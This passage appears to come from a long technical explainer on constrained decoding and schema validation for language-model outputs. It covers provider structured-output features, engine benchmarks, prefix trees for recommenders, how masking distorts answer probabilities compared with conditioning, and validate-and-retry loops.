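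### What the commercial interfaces promise

OpenAI launched enforced schemas in August 2024. Its *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that training alone brought a new model to 93% on the company's own test of complex schemas, and that constrained decoding raised this to 100%. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* announced a similar feature in November 2025.

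A developer describes the permitted output in JSON Schema, a standard language for this purpose. The shop's schema could be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "label": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["return", "return_damaged", "return_unwanted"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["label"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Without the `required` line, an empty object with no label would satisfy the schema. OpenAI makes developers mark every field as required, but fields are optional by default on Google's cloud platform, according to its guide *Structured output*.

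The providers' current guides also differ in these ways:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enum values | At most 1,000 in a schema | Text, numbers, true/false or null | Text only |
| Limits on schemas | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting | 24 optional fields, 16 fields with alternative types, 180 seconds to compile | Complex schemas can cause an error, for example if an enum has many values |
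| Unsupported features | Error | Error | Ignored |

An error is inconvenient, but it tells the developer that the constraint isn't in force. Ignoring a feature is riskier. For example, `pattern`, the keyword for a regular expression, is not on Google's list of supported fields, so a developer might believe that the schema restricts order numbers to a certain form when it doesn't. (This applies to the cloud platform. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* describes wider support in a separate interface.)

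Anthropic's constrained decoding, unusually, does not guarantee capitalization. If the enum contains "Conversation topic 3", Claude may return "Conversation Topic 3" with no error or warning. Under the strict definition, that is an out-of-set answer. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalization when comparing values and to avoid labels that differ only in capitals. The shop's lowercase labels should be fairly safe because they contain no spaces, and the change typically affects the first letter after a space.

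At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the guarantee also does not cover refusals or replies that hit the length limit. OpenAI returns refusals in a separate field, so a program can check that field before it looks for a label. The mask keeps each token valid, but a reply cut off at the length limit can still contain an unfinished object. A short label is unlikely to hit the limit unless the reply also has to include a long explanation.

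Some developer tools move a constraint from the decoder to other parts of the system. Anthropic's interface can't enforce a minimum value for a number, so most of its programming libraries remove the minimum from the schema and put it in the field's description. Some of these libraries then check the finished reply. The developer's code looks the same, but the model can now return a number below the minimum, and only the check will catch it.

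### Schemas that engines ignore or reject

Even an engine that accepts a schema may not enforce all of it. Geng and colleagues tested six engines on thousands of real schemas. In this table, "accepted" is the share of schemas that the engine processed without an error, and "valid" is the share for which it also produced an output that fitted:

| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid | Medium GitHub schemas: accepted | Medium GitHub schemas: valid |
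|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 100% | 90% | 100% | 38% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 77% | 57% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 79% | 52% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 72% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The open-source engines ran a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the commercial ones ran their own models, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. The results also date from January 2025, and all these products have probably changed since.

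The commercial engines accepted few of the harder schemas but nearly always produced valid output for those they accepted. Outlines did worse than the model alone on the GitHub schemas, mainly because it often ran out of time. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds to prepare a schema and another 40 for generation, but Outlines sometimes needed up to 10 minutes for common features such as enums and lists.

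They also ran the open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features, and counted the categories in which each kind of failure occurred at least once:

| Failure | Guidance | llama.cpp | Outlines | XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not process a schema | 25 | 37 | 42 | 3 |
| Blocked a valid output | 7 | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| Allowed an invalid output | 1 | 7 | 8 | 38 |

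XGrammar rarely failed to process a schema, but it allowed invalid outputs in 38 categories. This is the worst of the three failures for someone who relies on the guarantee, because a capable model will usually produce valid output anyway, so the gap is hard to notice. A developer can look for gaps by feeding an engine a few outputs that the schema forbids and checking that it blocks them.

In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) collected schemas that people had used to extract data from web pages, and sent 2,761 requests each to GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI rejected two schemas as invalid. Anthropic rejected 245 requests because of their schemas, which is 8.9% of all requests, or 18.8% of those where it either accepted or rejected the schema. The second rate rose from 4.5% for the simplest schemas to 91% for the most complex.

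Of the 245 rejections, 132 came from limits on size or compilation, and 89 came from schemas that allowed extra fields in ways Anthropic doesn't support. When Anthropic accepted the schema, 99.9% of the outputs matched it.

An earlier report of the same experiment gave a rejection rate of 62%. Most of the rejections happened because the researchers sent 16 requests at a time and exceeded a limit of 20 newly compiled schemas a minute. A system that writes a new schema for every message could hit the same limit, even if each schema is simple.

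The gap between the two providers is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Brach and colleagues left OpenAI's `strict` setting off. That setting makes OpenAI enforce a schema and reject unsupported features, so the two rejections don't show how many of these schemas OpenAI would accept with full enforcement.

### Catalogues with thousands of items

Recommender systems are a demanding test because the option set is a whole catalogue. In *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built three versions of RecLM on Llama 3 8B. In each version, the model learns to write a special marker before each recommendation. The system then restricts what can follow, and the model returns to ordinary text after the item.

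The three versions restrict the item in different ways. The table also gives their hit rates, meaning how often the top ten recommendations included the item that the user really chose next:

| Version | What follows the marker | Video games | Films and TV | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The system compares the model's hidden state with a list of numbers for each item, and inserts the title of the closest match | 6.0% | 11.5% | 6.0% |
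| Titles | The model writes a shortened title, restricted by a prefix tree | 8.7% | 14.7% | 6.6% |
| Codes | The model writes a code of four tokens, restricted by a prefix tree | 7.3% | 17.0% | 7.1% |

None of the three recommended an item from outside the catalogue. Titles worked best for the games catalogue, and codes worked best for the other two. The codes need a prefix tree because each of the four tokens has 256 possible values, which makes about 4.3 billion combinations, and nearly all of them don't correspond to any item.

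Liao and colleagues also measured how often other setups left the catalogue:

| Setup | Video games | Films and TV | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 61.2% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.3% | 52.5% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, with instructions to write the marker and a prefix tree after it | 2.6% | 11.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning, no prefix tree | 1.8% | 17.5% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning, with a prefix tree | 0% | 0% | 0% |

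In the third row, the tree applies only after the marker, so even a correct mask doesn't restrict items that the model mentions without writing the marker. The remaining out-of-set items probably appeared this way. In a separate test that asked for ten recommendations, the model without fine-tuning wrote exactly ten markers in only 40% to 72% of replies, depending on the catalogue, compared with 100% for the fine-tuned versions that use titles or codes. If a reply contains only the answer, the mask can apply from the first token, so this problem doesn't arise.

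Adding the tree to the fine-tuned model also raised its hit rate, from 7.3% to 7.5% for games, 13.3% to 14.0% for films and 4.0% to 5.8% for toys. The gain was largest where the model had invented the most items, which is consistent with the tree replacing invented items in the list with real ones.

Goksu and colleagues tested what a prefix tree does for the list as a whole. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings with a catalogue of 3,883 films, and asked for ten recommendations for each of 4,995 users:

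| Setup | Outside the catalogue | Lists with exactly ten films | Repeated films | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no prefix tree | 2.08% | 0.06% | 3.12% | 7.47% |
| The same model with a prefix tree | 0% | 0.02% | 4.86% | 7.43% |
| Trained to choose only among valid next tokens, with a prefix tree | 0% | 100% | 10.56% | 9.89% |
| Also trained on varied prompts | 0% | 100% | 8.01% | 10.67% |

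The tree eliminated invented films, but it didn't correct the length of the list, and repeats became more common. The decoder starts again at the root of the tree for each film, so it keeps no record of which films the model has already listed or how many. Further training taught the model to write lists of the right length, but the decoder doesn't guarantee it.

Liao and colleagues report no repeats when their models write titles under a prefix tree, which seems to conflict with this result. With codes, repeats made up 1.0% of film recommendations and 0.9% of toy recommendations. A tree alone can't prevent repeats, so something else in the title setup probably did, such as removing each item after its first use. A decoder can remove used items directly, and can also stop the reply from ending before the tenth item. The commercial interfaces offer less control. OpenAI and Google let a schema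 set the minimum and maximum length of a list, while Anthropic supports only a minimum of 0 or 1. None of their guides lists a way to forbid duplicates, so a program has to check for them afterwards.

The wording of the options also affected the hit rate. Goksu and colleagues first moved "The" to the front of titles, as in "The Matrix (1999)", so 18.4% of the catalogue began with the same token. When they used the original form instead, "Matrix, The (1999)", no opening token was shared by more than 1.8% of the catalogue, and the hit rate rose from 10.67% to 12.47%. More varied beginnings may make it easier for the model to choose the right branch. However, the change also altered the training text, so the shape of the tree may not explain the improvement.

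### Exactly what the guarantee covers

If the engine enforces the whole schema, and the model neither refuses nor runs out of tokens, the answer belongs to the set that the program supplied. That set can differ from the eligible answers if it is out of date. For example, the mask still allows a candidate who has since withdrawn. It also blocks a candidate whom election officials have since added to the ballot, even if the model has just read about the decision and could have named that candidate without the constraint.

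Constrained decoding guarantees a permitted answer, but that answer can still be wrong. In one demonstration, Willard and Louf asked GPT-2 what year the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. The correct answer is 1928. Without a constraint, the model generated "about 1895". When a pattern allowed only years from 1900 to 1999, it generated 1952.

Larger models make the same kind of mistake. Brach and colleagues checked 100 outputs from GPT-5-nano, having already discarded any that didn't fit their schemas. When they compared the values with the source web pages, they had to change 272 of 858, nearly a third.

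## Does constrained decoding change which permitted answer is chosen?

Constrained decoding can change the ranking of the permitted answers, sometimes moving the model's second choice among them to first. This happens because the mask checks only whether a token can still lead to a permitted answer, not how likely the model is to finish one after that token.

### Blocking `return`

Suppose the shop has retired its returns label and permits only `refund` and `exchange`. A customer wants to send back a jacket that is too small. The model's first token is `re` with probability 0.60, `exchange` with 0.30 and something else with 0.10. After `re`, the next token is `turn` with probability 0.95 and `fund` with 0.05. For simplicity, assume every reply is one word long.

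The model's probabilities for whole answers are then 57% for `return`, 30% for `exchange`, 3% for `refund` and 10% for anything else. Only `exchange` and `refund` are permitted, so the out-of-set probability is 67%. `exchange` is ten times as likely as `refund`.

The usual target is to keep that ratio and drop everything else, which statisticians call *conditioning* on the answer being permitted:

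$$P(y \mid \text{permitted}) = \frac{P(y)}{\sum_{y' \in S} P(y')} = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P_{\text{out}}}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the model's probability for the whole answer $y$, and $S$ is the option set. Conditioning on $S$ gives `refund` a probability of $0.03/0.33 = 9\%$ and `exchange` a probability of $0.30/0.33 = 91\%$.

Masking gives a different result. At the first step, it allows both `re` and `exchange`, because `re` can lead to `refund`. It removes the other 10% and rescales the rest, so `re` gets $0.60/0.90 = 67\%$ and `exchange` gets 33%. If the decoder picks `re`, the mask blocks `turn`, and `fund` rises from 5% to 100%. The shop therefore gets `refund` 67% of the time with sampling and every time with greedy decoding.

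In general, masking gives an answer this probability:

$$P_{\text{mask}}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\prod_t Z_t(y)}$$

where $Z_t(y)$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ on the way to $y$. The product is $0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.045$ for `refund` and 0.90 for `exchange`. Masking therefore gives the biggest boost to answers whose paths lost the most probability to the mask.

Conditioning can also choose the wrong label. A customer who wants to "return" a jacket may want the money back, which makes `refund` the closest permitted label. Masking would choose `refund`, but only because both words start with "re". If the most likely blocked word were `replacement`, which is closer in meaning to `exchange`, masking would still move its probability to `refund`.

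*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case from programming. A programmer using version 2.0 of the PyTorch library needs a function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model gives `matrix_rank` a probability of 57.44%, but this version no longer has that function. Its current name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, gets 19.21%, and an unrelated function, `matrix_power`, gets 0.20%. When a mask blocks `matrix_rank`, `matrix_power` rises to 57.70% because both names start with `matrix_`, while the correct function reaches only 20.12%.

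### When masking and conditioning agree

Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that masking ignores each token's *future validity*, which is the chance that the unmasked model would finish a permitted answer after writing that token. This chance is 0.05 for `re` and 1 for `exchange`. Multiplying each token's probability by its future validity gives $0.60 \times 0.05 = 0.03$ and $0.30 \times 1 = 0.30$, which are the proportions that conditioning requires. Masking treats every allowed token as if its future validity were 1, so it matches conditioning only if all the allowed tokens at a step have the same future validity.

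So a high out-of-set probability doesn't always distort the choice. In the earlier example with the cracked kettle, the model would have answered outside the option set 65% of the time without a mask. Masking gave `return_damaged`, `return` and `return_unwanted` about 70%, 23% and 6%, nearly the same as the 70%, 24% and 6% from conditioning. The mask removed nearly all of the blocked probability at steps that the three labels share, so it hardly changed their ratios.

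One-token codes also avoid the problem if the program reads only that token. (A code such as A could still attract probability from a sentence that starts "A refund would be fair", so codes that rarely begin a sentence are safer.)

The distortion can be large even for short lists. Nie and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the probabilities given by masking and by conditioning, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. For a choice between two answers, the distance is the difference in the probability of either one, which is 0.58 in the refund example. For sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings, the distances for Qwen3-8B ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. For writing balanced brackets, the distance reached 0.996.

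Masking and conditioning can give the same answer very different probabilities. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a model with no preference between digits, where the permitted answers are `00000` and the sixteen five-digit strings of 0s and 1s that start with 1. Conditioning gives each string a probability of 1/17, but masking gives `00000` a probability of 1/2, because the model picks 0 as the first digit half the time and `00000` is then the only permitted answer left.

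Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the same option set on Mixtral in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, using a prompt that asked for a string ending in 1. The model produced such a string about 90% of the time without a constraint, but only 30% of the time with the mask.

For a short list, the simplest solution is to score every whole label, as described earlier, then take the best one or sample in proportion to the scores. Both methods follow the conditioned probabilities exactly. Nie and colleagues did something equivalent inside the decoder for sets of up to 2,000 JSON strings, and the gap disappeared to within rounding error.

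Nested formats are harder because their option sets can be far too large to score. Nie and colleagues prove that an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist in general. They also tried a low-compute estimate with one token of lookahead, which reduced the distance by 14% on a bracket task but gave worse results on some of the small JSON sets.

### Sampling until the answer is permitted

A program can also use *rejection sampling*, which means letting the model write freely, discarding any answer outside the permitted set and trying again. This method is exact because every draw uses the model's own probabilities, so `exchange` is still ten times as common as `refund` among the accepted answers.

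The average number of draws is $1/(1 - P_{\text{out}})$, or about three in the refund example. Ten draws in a row would fail 1.8% of the time ($0.67^{10}$), so the program needs a limit on draws and a fallback when it reaches that limit. The method needs few extra draws if out-of-set answers are rare. At the 0.26% rate of eBay's largest model, it would take 1.003 draws on average, whereas a model that answers outside the set 99% of the time would need 100. The method also requires sampling, since greedy decoding would produce `return` every time.

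Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, offer a compromise that accepts some distortion in return for less computation than full resampling.

### Learning from blocked branches

Park and colleagues named the problem *grammar-aligned decoding*: sampling only permitted outputs, in the proportions that conditioning gives. Their method, ASAp, improves its estimates of future validity as it goes:

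1. Assume that every allowed token has a future validity of 1, as ordinary masking does.
2. Draw an answer with the mask.
3. Along the path of that answer, record how much probability the mask blocked.
4. Working back from the end, lower the estimates to match.
5. Draw again with the new estimates, and repeat.

If the first draw for the jacket is `refund`, ASAp records that only 5% of the probability after `re` leads to a permitted answer, and the next draw gives `refund` the correct 9% chance. If the first draw is `exchange`, ASAp records nothing about `re`, and `refund` still has a 67% chance on the next draw. Averaged over both cases, the chance of `refund` is 67% on the first draw, 28% on the second, 15% on the third and 11% on the fourth.

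Park and colleagues prove that ASAp's estimates converge to the true values, but a single draw is no better than masking. The estimates also depend on the prompt, so those from one customer's message can't be reused for the next. The shop would have to draw several answers for every message and keep the last.

ASAp can converge slowly when there are many branches. In tests with Mistral-7B, Li and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs for each problem in three sets of formal-language tasks and 100 for a toy binary-string problem. They measured how far the results were from the model's own probabilities, so lower scores are better. ASAp was much closer than masking on the binary strings (19.87 against 23.05), but slightly worse on average over all the problems (11.90 against 11.46).

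### Going back a step

The method that Li and colleagues propose, AdapTrack, can change its mind in the middle of an answer. For the jacket, it works like this:

1. The decoder picks `re`, which happens 67% of the time.
2. The mask then blocks `turn`, so AdapTrack learns that 95% of the probability after `re` is unusable.
3. It recalculates the probability that `re` should have had, which falls from 67% to 9%.
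4. It keeps `re` with probability $0.091/0.667 = 0.136$. Otherwise it goes back and picks `exchange`.

The overall chance of `refund` is $0.667 \times 0.136 = 9\%$, the same as with conditioning, and the shop needs only one answer per message. The guarantee is weaker with more branches. Li and colleagues prove that the proportions are right among the answers AdapTrack has explored, but AdapTrack still treats unexplored branches as fully valid. Its average score in the comparison with ASAp was 9.97, the best of the three methods.

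They also tested AdapTrack on 419 functions that belong to the first version of TensorFlow, another programming library. The second version still has these functions, but under longer names that start with `compat.v1`. A model that begins with the old name therefore gets trapped, much as in the PyTorch example. These are the shares of correct function names under greedy decoding:

| Model and test | No mask | Masking | AdapTrack |
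|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, the 419 functions | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, the 419 functions | 6.0% | 11.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, 1,000 real code files | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, 1,000 real code files | 18.9% | 31.1% | 41.9% |

Both tests use functions chosen because their names had changed, so ordinary code should benefit less. On HumanEval, a general programming test, AdapTrack raised Qwen's score from 64.2% to 69.2%, but StarCoder2's only from 37.1% to 37.7%. Despite its distortion, masking still did better than no mask in every row of the table.

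AdapTrack called the model about 60% more often than masking did when the names had changed, and 20% more often when they had not. Allowing it to go back only two to eight tokens kept most of the benefit. Like ASAp, AdapTrack requires changes to the decoder, so it mainly suits people who run the model themselves.

### Drafting before constraining

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, change the prompt and leave the decoder as it is. The model first writes a draft with no constraint. The program then adds the draft to the prompt and has the model generate the final answer with a mask. In the jacket example, the model might write in its draft that the customer needs a larger size and should get an exchange. With that draft in the prompt, the model gives `exchange` a much higher probability, so the mask removes little probability.

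This method doesn't sample from the conditioned distribution defined above, because the draft changes the probabilities. The earlier failure can also still occur. If the draft's answer is `return`, the mask will still turn it into `refund`.

Reddy and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on maths and logic problems, counting an answer only if it was correct and in the required format. Having the models write a draft first raised the average score from 32.9% to 43.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 1B model's score rose from 15.2% to 39.0% and the 14B model's from 86.4% to 95.2%.

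Running time on MATH500, a set of 500 harder maths problems, rose by between 13% and 46%, depending on the model. Part of the benefit comes from the extra text. When both methods had the same total number of tokens, the gain on MATH500 shrank from 23.2 points to 3.4 for the 1.5B model and from 6.4 to 3.6 for the 8B model. Short token budgets may have cut off some drafts, so this comparison could slightly understate the gain.

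The second step also introduced errors. It kept a correct draft answer only 73% to 84% of the time and almost never corrected a wrong one.

Another option is to train the model for the constraint in advance. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs that fit the input well according to a frozen copy of the model. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this method beat masked greedy decoding by 9.8 points on average. It adds no compute per reply but requires extra training.

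### Does masking make models less accurate?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models perform worse when they have to reason inside a format such as JSON. The company dottxt, which develops the Outlines engine, replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the comparisons were unfair. A run with a mask often has a different prompt and output format from a run without one, and either difference could affect the score.

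Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Constrained Decoding*. They compared runs of eleven open models with and without a mask, keeping the prompt and format the same. They also distinguished *format constraints*, which only require a structure such as a JSON object with an answer field, from *validity constraints*, which also restrict the answer itself, as an option set does.

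In one task, the model takes the last letter of each of four names and joins them. The validity constraint requires exactly four letters. The table shows accuracy for two output formats, one with the reasoning inside the JSON object and one with free reasoning before it:

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON: no mask | Format mask | Format and validity mask | Free reasoning first: no mask | Format mask | Format and validity mask |
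|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 35.8% | 43.8% | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

Llama3-8B scored 71.0% when it reasoned freely first and 2.0% when it reasoned inside JSON. Both runs used a mask, so the mask can't explain the difference. Format mattered much less for the strongest model.

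The largest gain from a validity constraint was 17.4 points, for Llama3-8B with free reasoning. In one reply, a model listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya". Requiring four letters produced "oyaa". In another, the model wrote "H E N E", and the mask removed the spaces. A validation program could also have removed the spaces, but it would have needed the reasoning to restore the missing letter.

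The strict scoring also makes some of the gains from format masks look larger than they would be in practice. Nguyen and colleagues count JSON inside code-block markers as a failure, although a program can easily remove the markers. On GSM8K with JSON reasoning, only 0.2% of Gemma2-9B's replies passed the format check without a mask, and its score rose from 0% to 86.7% with both masks.

The shop could sensibly let the model reason freely and apply the mask only to the final label. In these experiments, doing this in a single reply added fewer than 15 tokens, while using a second model call to extract the answer nearly doubled the token count.

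The prompt should also list the same labels that the mask allows. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words left accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points when the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing" but the prompt still asked for the original labels. The shop would create the same kind of mismatch if it removed `return` from the mask but left it in the prompt.

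### What the theorem compares

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking cannot lower expected accuracy under certain assumptions:

- The prompt, the required format and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without the mask.
- The option set contains the right answer, in a form that the scoring program accepts.
- At every step, at least one allowed token has a probability above zero.

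The proof follows from the formula for masking. If $y^*$ is the right answer, then

$$P_{\text{mask}}(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t(y^*)} \geq P(y^*)$$

because every $Z_t$ is at most 1. Accuracy strictly improves if the right answer has some chance to begin with and the mask removes any probability along its path. The result also holds for greedy choice. If the unmasked model already gives the right answer, each of its tokens was both allowed and the most probable, so the mask changes nothing.

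The refund example satisfies these assumptions. This is the chance of a correct answer when the shop samples one reply:

| Right answer | No mask | Masking | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `exchange` | 30% | 33% | 91% |
| `refund` | 3% | 67% | 9% |

Masking beats the unconstrained model in both rows, as the theorem guarantees. But the unconstrained model writes `return` or something else 67% of the time, and all of those replies count as wrong under the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover how masking compares with conditioning, which is far better than masking when the right answer is `exchange` and far worse when it is `refund`.

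Which one is more accurate overall depends on how often each answer is right. Suppose that, across many messages like this one, the conditioned probabilities are accurate, so `exchange` is right 91% of the time. Then expected accuracy is 28% with no mask, 36% with masking and 83% with conditioning. The theorem and the complaint about distortion are both correct because they compare masking with different alternatives.

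The same difference helps explain why Reddy and colleagues blame the mask where Nguyen and colleagues blame prompts and formats. On MATH500, Reddy and colleagues first counted any correct answer, whatever its format. Adding the schema to the prompt cost the six models 0.2 to 5.2 points, and adding the mask cost a further 9.4 to 27.6. Their main results, however, also include a score for prompting alone that counts invalid JSON as wrong. Putting the two together gives this picture for four of the models:

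| Model | Schema in prompt, any format accepted | Schema in prompt, invalid JSON counted as wrong | Schema in prompt, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 3B | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| 7B | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| 14B | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

The mask appears to reduce accuracy greatly compared with the first column of scores and hardly at all compared with the second, though the prompts behind the two columns may differ slightly. If a program would discard invalid JSON anyway, the mask loses little. But if a person or a second model call could recover the answer from free text, much of the accuracy in the first column is available. Drafting the answer first is an attempt to exploit this.

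The mask can still lower accuracy when it covers the reasoning as well as the answer. On GSM8K, it lowered the 14B model's score from 91.1% to 86.4%, even with invalid JSON counted as wrong, although it raised the scores of the other five models. The theorem doesn't rule out such a drop, because it assumes the same reasoning with and without the mask. In this test, the schema put the solution steps inside the JSON object, so the mask could change them.

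### Valid JSON with wrong values

Current models often produce the right format without any mask. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source, a question and a schema, and checked each value against a reference answer. The main test put the schema in the prompt but did not enforce it. On 5,000 text records, 18 of the models produced JSON that fitted the schema more than 95% of the time. The best model, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of the values right, and the worst got 69.3%. No model got every value right in more than 52.6% of records.

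The scoring is strict, so these figures probably understate how useful the outputs are. "United States" counts as wrong if the reference says "American", and a list with correct items in a different order loses marks. Singh and colleagues also estimate that about 3% of the text records had errors in their reference answers, though they corrected the ones they found. (They work for the company behind one of the tested models, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall.)

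Accuracy was lower on other material, with best scores of 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meetings. The models received both as text, so their own image or speech recognition can't explain the drop.

Enforcing the schema had little effect on how many values were correct. Singh and colleagues tried it with three models on the 115 meeting records, and the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, the share of replies that fitted the schema fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. In one meeting, the speakers gave a product's target age as 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35". Any mask built from the schema would allow that answer because it is valid text for the field.

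## What can checking and retrying catch that constrained decoding cannot?

A mask has to allow or block each token before the answer is complete. A validation program reads the finished reply, so it can compare parts of the reply with each other, with the source text and with outside records. In the meeting example, a program that searched the transcript for the returned age range could have rejected "25 to 35", provided the range was written in the same form in the transcript.

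When a reply fails a check, the program can ask for another one. The usual loop works like this:

1. Put the task and the schema in the prompt, and let the model write a reply.
2. Parse the reply, which means converting its text into a data object.
3. Check the object against the schema and any further rules. If it passes, accept it.
4. If it fails, add the faulty reply and the error message to the conversation, and ask again.
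5. After a fixed number of attempts, stop and use a fallback, such as passing the message to a person.

The loop doesn't need the model's token scores, so it works with any model that returns text. But each retry requires another model call, and some inputs never get a valid reply. At a temperature of zero, the same prompt gives the same reply, so *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) recommends changing the prompt for each retry and stopping early if the model repeats itself.

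### Conditions that an ordinary schema cannot express

Suppose the shop asks a model to list the items a customer mentions, count them, name the one to send back, and give the order number. The model returns this:

```json
{
  "items": ["kettle", "toaster"],
  "item_count": 3,
  "return_item": "lid",
  "order": "A1047"
}
```

The reply fits a schema that asks for a list of text, a whole number and two more pieces of text. But the list has two items, not three, and the lid isn't one of them. Suppose also that the return period for order A1047 ended yesterday. JSON Schema has no keyword for any of these conditions. With Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, the shop can write them as ordinary code:

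```python
class ReturnRequest(BaseModel):
    items: list[str]
    item_count: int
    return_item: str
    order: str

    @model_validator(mode="after")
    def check(self, info: ValidationInfo):
        if self.item_count != len(self.items):
            raise ValueError(f"items has {len(self.items)} entries")
        if self.return_item not in self.items:
            raise ValueError(f"return_item must be one of {self.items}")
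        if self.order not in info.context["returnable_orders"]:
            raise ValueError("this order is not open for returns")
        return self
```

The program looks up the customer's returnable orders in the database and passes them in as `context`. This version stops at the first problem it finds, so the model would receive the error about the count before the one about the lid.

The shop could also look up the returnable orders first and put them in an enum, as a rule program can compute the eligible candidates in advance. That doesn't work if the program can't identify the customer until the model has read the message. It also misses anything that changes while the model is writing, such as a candidate's withdrawal. So a database check just before the program acts on the answer is useful even with a mask.

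Retrying is the wrong response to some of these failures. If the customer meant order A1047, asking the model for a returnable order may lead it to name a different one, which would pass the check. The program should handle an expired order itself.

### What fails when only the prompt states the schema

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) ran this loop with nine OpenAI and Anthropic models without constrained decoding. The models answered general-knowledge and finance questions in three steps: identify the people, places and other entities in the question, gather facts about them, and write an answer. Each step had its own schema and allowed up to four attempts.

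Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed, or 28.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for 878 of the failures, and the rate without it is 9.3%.

Verma sorted the failures with a program that first checks the raw text for a code fence (a line of backticks that marks a block of code), prose before the JSON, or a copy of the schema in place of an answer. If it finds none of these, it sorts the failure by the type of error Pydantic reported.

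| Main problem | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence around the JSON | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text or list too long or too short | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier doesn't match the required pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| Copy of the schema | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not in the enum | 8 | 0.7% |
| JSON that a program can't parse | 1 | 0.1% |

A program can delete the fence around a reply, but only 48.0% of the fenced replies passed once Verma removed it. The other 354 had another fault, nearly always excessive length.

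The fence also hid that fault from the model. Pydantic reported only that the text wasn't valid JSON, so the first retry message didn't mention the length limit. Haiku ran out of attempts in 24 cases, and in all 24 the same field was too long on every attempt. In 23 of them, the model received only one message about length before its last attempt. Verma suggests removing the fence before writing the error message, but has not tested whether this helps.

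Only 8 of 1,126 failures were enum violations. All eight happened on the first attempt at the first step, in 0.8% of 973 replies, and retries fixed every one. Each of the 973 replies contained three to six enum values, so the rate per value was roughly 0.1% to 0.3%, close to the 0.26% for eBay's largest model.

Models like these therefore seem good at keeping to a short list of familiar words, so a validator will mostly catch format errors. The enums had only three to seven options, such as "person", "place" and "organization", so the result is weak evidence about large catalogues. It also doesn't cover recently changed lists, on which Kapiczyński's model did so badly.

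The schemas also included checks between fields, such as whether a count matched its list and whether the main entity was one of those listed. None of the 2,875 attempts that reached these checks failed them. The lists had at most eight items, so the conditions were easy to meet, and the prompt stated all of them. Four attempts failed a different check written in code, the only rule the prompt left out.

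Models with similar failure rates can need different fixes. GPT-4o mini failed on 13.6% of attempts, most often because of identifiers; Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 15.7%, most often because of length; and GPT-4o failed on 16.0%, most often because it copied the schema. Sometimes the schema is at fault. When Verma rechecked Sonnet's 178 stored replies with higher length limits, failures fell from 28 to 10.

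### One task, six implementations

Most developers use a library to run the loop. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) compared five Python frameworks and a plain version built on OpenAI's library. All six used GPT-4o mini with the same schemas. The tasks included extracting fields from invoices, writing database queries and routing support requests. Each version ran 300 examples three times, for a total of 5,400 results.

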